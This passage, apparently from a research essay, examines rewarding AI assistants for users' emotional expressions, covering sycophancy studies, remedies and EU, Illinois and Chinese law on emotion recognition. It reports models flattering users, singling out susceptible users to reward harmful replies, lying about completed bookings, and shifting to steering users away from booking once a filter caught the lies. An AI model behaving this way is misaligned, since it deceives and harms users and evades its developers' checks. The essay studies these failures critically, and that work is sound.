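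The experiment used simulated users, which limits what it proves. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of these users reward harmful replies, and they call their set-up for the risky-behaviour conversations unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model trained this way will learn to single out such users if they exist and it can recognise them. It doesn't show how common they are. In a voice product, the model might have more cues for recognising them, since a voice can suggest that someone is old, drunk or close to tears.

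OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

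Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum thread, reproduces the company's first explanation, in which OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". We can't attribute the failure to the ratings alone, because the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI didn't report testing each change separately afterward.

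A 2026 study in *Science* makes the trial users' approval less surprising. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, AI models were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing point of view. Participants who got advice from a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict were less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right. They preferred it to blunter models even when its advice was bad, and their pleasure was presumably real, so a camera might well have recorded it.

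### Warmth and factual errors

An assistant trained on good reactions would probably also become warmer, as the chatbots and simulated-user models in earlier experiments did. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025) tested how warmth affects accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer versions.

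The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The paper's abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, but the average increase in the main analysis was 7.4 points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, but the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

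As a check, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining itself didn't cause the errors. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but errors still rose by 7 points after adjusting for length.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models to imitate a warm style and never rewarded them for anyone's reaction. Their result shows that a developer can make a model less accurate without rewarding flattery, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. It doesn't show that training on expressions would cause the same errors, but a company that rewards users' smiles could face both lost accuracy from the warm style and flattery from the reward.

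It also makes the steady mathematics score that Wang and colleagues reported less reassuring. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests, but they became more likely to agree with a sad user's mistake. To rule out this problem, researchers would have to test the model with users who are upset and wrong.

Wang and colleagues say that using varied simulated users and showing the reasons for each emotion score make their reward harder to exploit. But they also found that models that didn't write out their reasoning settled into safe replies such as "I'm here for you". These replies aren't deceptive, and a person might welcome one, but after ten she might wonder whether the assistant had read her message.

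### Would voices and faces be any different?

All of this evidence comes from text, but the problem should carry over to voices and faces because it arises from the gap between what pleases people and what helps them. Expressions could make it worse in some ways. People can stop and think before clicking a thumbs-up, but they often smile before considering whether the answer is true. Cameras and microphones also collect reactions from people who would never click, so training could proceed much faster.

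In other ways, the text results may exaggerate the danger. Simulated users react consistently, whereas a real user may frown at something unrelated to the conversation. Expression scores are also noisy, so a training algorithm may not detect that one flattering phrase works slightly better than another. But noise protects people only until there is enough data to average it out, and the companies best placed to do this training have the most users.

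A text version of the proposal already exists. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on what users typed after a model's reply. Its labelling rules give a high mark when a user builds on an answer with excitement or approval, as in "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" If the message shows no clear attitude, the labeller can look at the quality of the answer instead. This is a sensible safeguard, but a wrong answer could still get a high mark if the user responds with enthusiasm.

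Advocates could reply that voices and faces are better than clicks because they are harder to fake and carry more information. Biometric Update reported that Cowen hoped such signals would let AI reconstruct people's preferences "from first principles".

The point about faking is only partly true, since people can fake even a Duchenne smile. The more important danger is that training can reward flattery even when users' expressions are sincere. In the business-plan example, the user smiles because she feels flattered, and the score correctly records that she is pleased.

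The point about richness is stronger, because 48 expression scores might distinguish amusement from relief, which a thumbs-up can't. If people respond to flattery with a look of pride and to useful news with a look of interest, a developer could give pride no weight and greatly reduce the incentive to flatter. The 2019 chatbot study weakly supports this, since training on sentiment worked slightly better than training on votes.

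But a richer signal helps only if good and bad replies produce different expressions and the developer knows which is which. A patient who hears that a lump is harmless will look relieved whether or not it is. More recordings wouldn't solve this, because they would make a reward model better at predicting smiles, not at judging whether a reply was good. More data helped in the experiments by Gao and colleagues because the gold model, the standard the researchers cared about, supplied every label.

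### Remedies

A developer could leave expression scores out of the reward and monitor them for signs of trouble. Training would then not directly push the scores up, so they would remain more trustworthy. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a sudden rise in frustrated sighs after an update could be just as informative.

An alarm based on users' negative reactions would catch assistants that annoy people but miss those that charm them, because flattered users don't show annoyance. An average across all of a company's users would also miss harm to 2% of them. And an alarm works only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's expert testers raised concerns about a GPT-4o update, but the company launched it anyway. It has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns. If developers keep adjusting a model until the alarm stops, they gradually turn the alarm back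 into a training target.

A developer can also ask users whether a reply helped after they have had a chance to find out. In the business-plan example, suppose users later rate the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.2. If the developer weights the immediate expression and the later report equally, the honest reply scores 0.55 and the flattering one 0.45. At β = 0.1, flattery then falls to 4% instead of rising to 86%. With these ratings, flattery increases unless the later report gets at least 40% of the weight.

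If users never discover that the praise was empty, they might rate both replies 0.5 later. Flattery would then still score 0.2 higher overall, and its share would rise to 45%. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. OpenAI's admission about short-term feedback and the booking simulations both suggest that judging too early is part of the problem. The *Science* study suggests that some people will keep approving of bad advice, so a developer should ask about outcomes ("Did you get the loan?") as well as satisfaction.

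OpenAI's experience supports keeping any reward based on approval small, because the company partly blames the update on new reward signals that diluted the main one. In the example, cutting the expression score's weight to a quarter shrinks flattery's advantage from 0.4 to 0.1, and at β = 0.1 flattery's share reaches 23% rather than 86%. An accuracy reward that adds 0.2 to the honest reply's score would more than cancel the remaining advantage.

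If the two replies earn the same reward otherwise, cutting the score's weight to a quarter has the same effect as making β four times larger, which only slows the shift towards flattery. Capping the score may work better. If the developer treats every score above 0.3 as 0.3, the assistant is rewarded for making an unhappy user content but not for making a contented user delighted. The honest and flattering replies then get the same score, and flattery stays at 10%. The drawback is that the developer learns nothing from real delight.

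**An independent measure can be held out of training.** The gold reward in the 2022 experiments was held out, so it revealed the decline. Wang and colleagues provide a modest example with their simulated users. Their best model gained 66 points on the emotional-support test it had trained for, but only 24 on casual conversation, from 37.8 to 62.1. The gain in casual conversation is a better guide to how widely the skill had spread, though a simulated user's emotions determined both scores.

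Choosing the measure is hard. OpenAI checked its update partly with thumbs-up data, the same kind of evidence it had added to the reward. Williams and colleagues used established tests of sycophancy, which missed a model that flattered only susceptible users. For a tutor, a good held-out measure might be an unaided test a month later, with results for the weakest students reported separately. But if a developer keeps choosing whichever model does best on that test, it too will eventually stop being a reliable check.

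Adjusting for each person's usual expressiveness might improve predictions, as Cowen and colleagues' comparison of American and Japanese faces showed that adjusting for a country's can. But it wouldn't remove the incentive to flatter, because subtracting the same amount from a user's scores for both replies leaves the flattering one 0.4 ahead.

How developers store the baselines also creates a risk. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually have no information about the paid raters who judge them, so they can't exploit an individual rater's weaknesses. Giving a model a profile of what makes a certain user smile would remove that protection. Developers can limit the risk by using the baseline to calculate the reward without giving the assistant access to the baseline.

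**Letting users set the goal.** A student might tell a tutor that she wants to pass her French exam in June, even if the lessons are tiring. Her frowns would then count against a lesson only to the extent that they predicted failure or she asked for them to count. This allows for different people wanting different things. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also acknowledges these differences, saying that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

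The evidence on goals that people choose in the moment is mixed. Participants in the *Science* study preferred the flattering model, and the simulated therapy users wanted encouragement to do things that would hurt them. A goal that someone sets in advance and can check afterwards is safer than a slider marked "supportive". Some users won't want to set a goal, so developers will still have to choose a default.

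Researchers have also tested more direct remedies, such as penalising or filtering bad replies. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. In the business-plan example, that penalty is 0.4, equal to flattery's advantage. Applying the penalty requires software that can recognise flattery. Flattery is easier to recognise when a user says that the capital of France is London than when she asks whether her novel is good.

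Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, but the harmful behaviour persisted even when these made up as much as 75% of the data. In the therapy-like conversations, the examples improved the model's scores on standard safety tests without making it much safer. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking simulation the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking, a behaviour the filter was less likely to catch.

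## Legal and ethical limits on reading emotions

Whether a developer may legally train an assistant on emotional cues in a user's voice, such as sighs, can depend on where the user is. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company may score the emotion in a customer's voice during a call if it tells the customer, but it usually may not do this to its workers.

### The European ban

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data covers measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice, even if the measurements don't identify anyone.

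This definition may cover some expression scores and not others. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act Spotlight on Emotional Recognition Systems in the Workplace* (2025) explains that the definition excludes the mere observation of an apparent expression. It would therefore probably exclude the "smile" score from Hume AI's first API but include the "joy" score for the same face. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says that pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so the definition could cover a voice model's amusement score but not its tiredness score.

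Hume AI could argue that even the amusement score only predicts what listeners would say. I doubt this argument would help a developer who collects the scores to learn whether users are happy, because that developer is inferring users' feelings.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban doesn't mention intentions, which the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes. Software that inferred from an employee's voice that he intended to resign could therefore count as emotion recognition without breaking the ban. EUobserver cites this mismatch as one of many problems with how the Act treats these systems.

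Recital 44, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reasons for the ban. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) quotes the recital on the technology's "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability", which match three of the tests that Barrett and colleagues set for facial expressions. The recital's other reason is that employers and schools have power over the people they measure, who may not feel free to refuse. Only this second reason can explain why the ban stops at work and education, because the technology's flaws apply equally in a shop. In comments to the Dutch data protection authority, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), an American campaign group, argued for prohibiting emotion recognition in all contexts.

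The ban has an exception for systems sold strictly for medical or safety reasons, such as therapy. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. According to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, an employer can't use emotion recognition to assess employees' well-being or motivation. Scoring employees' voices would therefore be illegal even if the employer wanted to make them happier.

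### Customers, staff, pupils and text

The Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They aren't binding, but they show how it would treat several borderline cases.

The ban doesn't apply to a call centre that scores its customers, so the centre may use Hume AI's software to judge whether a caller sounds frustrated.

It is illegal for a call centre to score its staff's emotions with the same system it uses on customers. Conventus Law notes that the centre may track customers' emotions only if it doesn't track employees' emotions at the same time. Because a phone call contains both voices, the centre would have to separate them before scoring either. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, staff may use such a tool to practise if the results don't reach the human resources department.

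The centre could also score only its customers' emotions and rank employees by how angry their callers sound. The ban wouldn't seem to apply, because the software wouldn't infer the employees' own emotions. But their jobs would still depend on the scores, and the Act separately lists AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk.

Schools in the EU can't use emotion recognition to infer students' interest or attention, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists monitoring teachers' attention as another example in *Prohibited practices*. Training an AI tutor on students' expressions, as Hume AI suggests, would therefore be illegal in an EU classroom. The Commission's guidelines allow a language-learning app to read the emotions of someone who uses it independently,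 but the ban applies if a school requires its pupils to use the app.

The words in a text alone aren't biometric data, so a tutor may respond to a pupil who types "I'm lost". The way a person types is biometric, however, and Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices* (2025) lists inferring employees' emotions from their keystrokes among the banned uses. EVI also uses biometric data because it derives its emotion labels partly from the user's voice, even though it passes them to the language model as text.

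Speech-to-speech models are harder to classify because they may respond to a user's tone without producing an emotion label. A regulator would have to decide whether inferring emotions was part of their purpose. Google's affective dialogue setting seems closer to meeting the definition than a model that happens to soften its voice. If regulators mainly looked for explicit labels, developers would have a reason to prefer the designs that are hardest to inspect.

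### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | Sellers and users of the system | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duty to inform people | The organisation using the system | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties | Mainly the developer, with some duties for the organisation using it | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

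The Act classifies emotion recognition that it doesn't ban as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

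The duty to inform people was not postponed. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says this duty covers recordings analysed later as well as live conversations. A company that runs last year's calls through an expression model to build a training set must therefore tell the callers. But Article 50 doesn't require the company to say what the system is for, so a notice could mention emotion recognition and leave out training. European data protection law partly fills this gap, because it generally requires companies to tell people why they are using their personal data.

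The Omnibus may also make it easier to check emotion models for errors that differ between groups. A developer checking whether a model scores one ethnic group as angrier needs the ethnicity of the people in the test, and European law treats ethnicity as sensitive data. The Omnibus lets more developers and users of AI process such data to find and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

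No regulator seems to have publicly fined anyone yet for breaking the AI Act's emotion recognition ban. The clearest enforcement case came before the Act, in 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (well over half a million euros) for using software to analyse customers' emotions in recorded calls. The bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. The authority found that the bank hadn't properly informed callers or given them a real chance to object. So a use that the AI Act permits can still break data protection law.

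### Consent in Illinois and dependence in China

The United States has no federal equivalent of the European ban. The strictest state law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeatedly scanning one person in the same way counts as a single violation. A developer who negligently scanned 10,000 Illinois users without consent could still owe $10 million.

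The Illinois biometric privacy law doesn't mention emotions, and software can score a laugh without creating a voiceprint. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta because the law didn't cover face data that couldn't identify anyone. A developer who scores each recording and keeps nothing else might avoid liability for the same reason. Avoiding liability would be harder for a developer who corrects for differences in expressiveness by recognising returning users' voices and comparing each user with their own baseline.

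American campaigners have also tried consumer protection law. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* describes the group's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews. HireVue later stopped analysing applicants' faces, but the complaint does not establish that the company broke the law.

Limits on measuring emotion don't address everything an emotional AI system might do. In *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots*, Jurcys argues that the debate focuses too much on recognising emotion and too little on systems that imitate empathy. For example, a companion chatbot could make someone dependent on it without measuring the emotion in their voice.

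China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025, and the South China Morning Post reported that the new rules would take effect in July 2026. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. It also required separate consent before a provider trained a model on users' conversations. The draft therefore required some emotion measurement to protect people, which is the same reason Europe restricts it. A provider can't easily notice that a user is becoming dependent without monitoring them in some way.

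### Developers' own rules

In June 2022, before the AI Act was adopted, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from its Azure face-analysis service, along with estimates of attributes such as age and gender. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences held across uses, regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns. Existing customers had a year to stop using these features. Microsoft kept the option of using them in controlled tools for disabled people, such as its Seeing AI app for blind users.

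Hume AI sells the technology on the condition, set out in its *Use case guidelines*, that commercial customers follow the ethical guidelines of the Hume Initiative. The initiative's committee included Cowen, Keltner, outside academics, a privacy lawyer and a former Affectiva research director. Its *Guiding Principles* requires the continuing informed consent of everyone the technology affects. It also opposes using emotional behaviour to serve other people's goals, such as sales or habit formation. Under these principles, developers should decide whether to increase users' laughter by considering their well-being, rather than let an algorithm learn to increase it to keep them online.

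This would rule out much of what critics fear, but its test of benefit has a weakness because the Initiative counts emotional expression itself as one of several proxies for well-being. A developer could train an assistant to make users smile, then cite the extra smiles as evidence that it had helped them. The Initiative also asks for reported satisfaction, health outcomes and progress towards goals, and a developer who took those seriously would be much less likely to mistake smiles for benefit.

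Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) are less idealistic. They give the company a perpetual licence to train its products on customers' data, and require customers to promise that they have the necessary consents. If the tenant from earlier speaks to an assistant built on EVI, the developer must get her permission, and must cover Hume AI's costs if she sues over her data. The licence presumably matters less to developers who choose not to let Hume AI retain their conversations.

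The standard terms also exclude health information protected by American privacy law, so a US clinic that wanted EVI to phone patients after surgery would need a separate agreement. Another clause forbids customers from publishing benchmarks or performance information about the service. This ban is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's call for rigorous, collaborative science, and it makes it harder for customers to contribute the independent tests that the field needs.

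Hume AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids customers from training other AI systems without authorisation, although the company's FAQ suggested using expression measures to fine-tune a tutor. A developer who wants to train on these measures should get written permission first.

Hume AI's policy bans surveillance tools but has no specific rule about inferring emotions, while some competitors have one. Inworld, which sells voice AI, bars customers from inferring emotions in workplaces and education except for medical or safety reasons. MorphCast, which sells facial emotion analysis, bars inferring the emotions of workers and job candidates. Hume AI's terms do prohibit illegal uses, so the lack of a specific rule would not allow a European employer to infer emotions where the law forbids it.

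It is hard to judge from outside how strictly Hume AI enforces its rules. In the blog post *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI*, ntietz (2024) recalled a product manager's assurance that the company vetted every use, and reported that it required written consent from people who spoke to its AI by phone. But ntietz worried that a less careful company would build something similar.

### If the scores were accurate

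If software could read feelings perfectly, the scientific doubts in Recital 44 would disappear, but the objection from mental privacy, the idea that people should control who can access their thoughts and feelings, would become stronger. A user who doesn't want to discuss her divorce might tell an assistant that she is fine, and a perfect system would record that she isn't. She can control her words much more easily than her voice, and until now the software's inaccuracy has given her some protection. *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*, from the engineering standards body IEEE, treats emotional data as more intimate than a name or address.

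Consent is also difficult to obtain from everyone in the room. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* suggests that an emotion-tracking video game could show a pop-up before play begins. The player will see it, but her flatmate on the sofa may not, and the microphone will record his laugh too. The developer could discard every voice except the player's, but the software might need a voiceprint to recognise her, and Illinois regulates voiceprints. If either of them later withdraws consent, deleting the recording won't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

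Companies can also use accurate scores against the people they measure. Suppose a furniture shop's assistant quotes £900 for a sofa. It keeps that price for a caller who sounds delighted but drops it to £800 for one who sighs. The first caller pays £100 more for sounding pleased, and more accurate measurement would make the assistant better at setting prices this way. Andrew McStay, who chairs an IEEE group on the ethics of artificial empathy, and his colleague Vian Bakir call the underlying problem "fiduciary misalignment", a conflict over whose interests the AI serves. The workplace ban doesn't cover the shop. The Act's separate ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm is at stake, and paying an extra £100 for a sofa probably doesn't meet that threshold.

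Advocates answer that technology companies already exploit emotion without measuring it. The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* argues that algorithms trained on clicks and engagement have learned to use emotional cues to increase both. A news feed can keep people reading by making them angry even if nobody measures their anger. If its developers did measure it, they could see the effect and change the feed, and a regulator could question them if they failed to do so.

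This is a good argument for measuring emotion in some people, but a weak one for measuring it in everyone. A feed trained on clicks doesn't need a camera, so adding one gives the company new information, and the company may be the only one to see the results. To find out whether a product makes people angry, it could pay a few thousand volunteers to be recorded, and record no one else. That would usually be enough to compare two versions of an assistant, and an outside auditor could publish the result. Volunteers may differ from other users, especially if shy people decline, but surveys have the same problem and statisticians can partly correct for it. Developers would most want to record everyone when training a model on people's reactions, because the model may need far more data to learn from such noisy signals than an auditor needs to check it.
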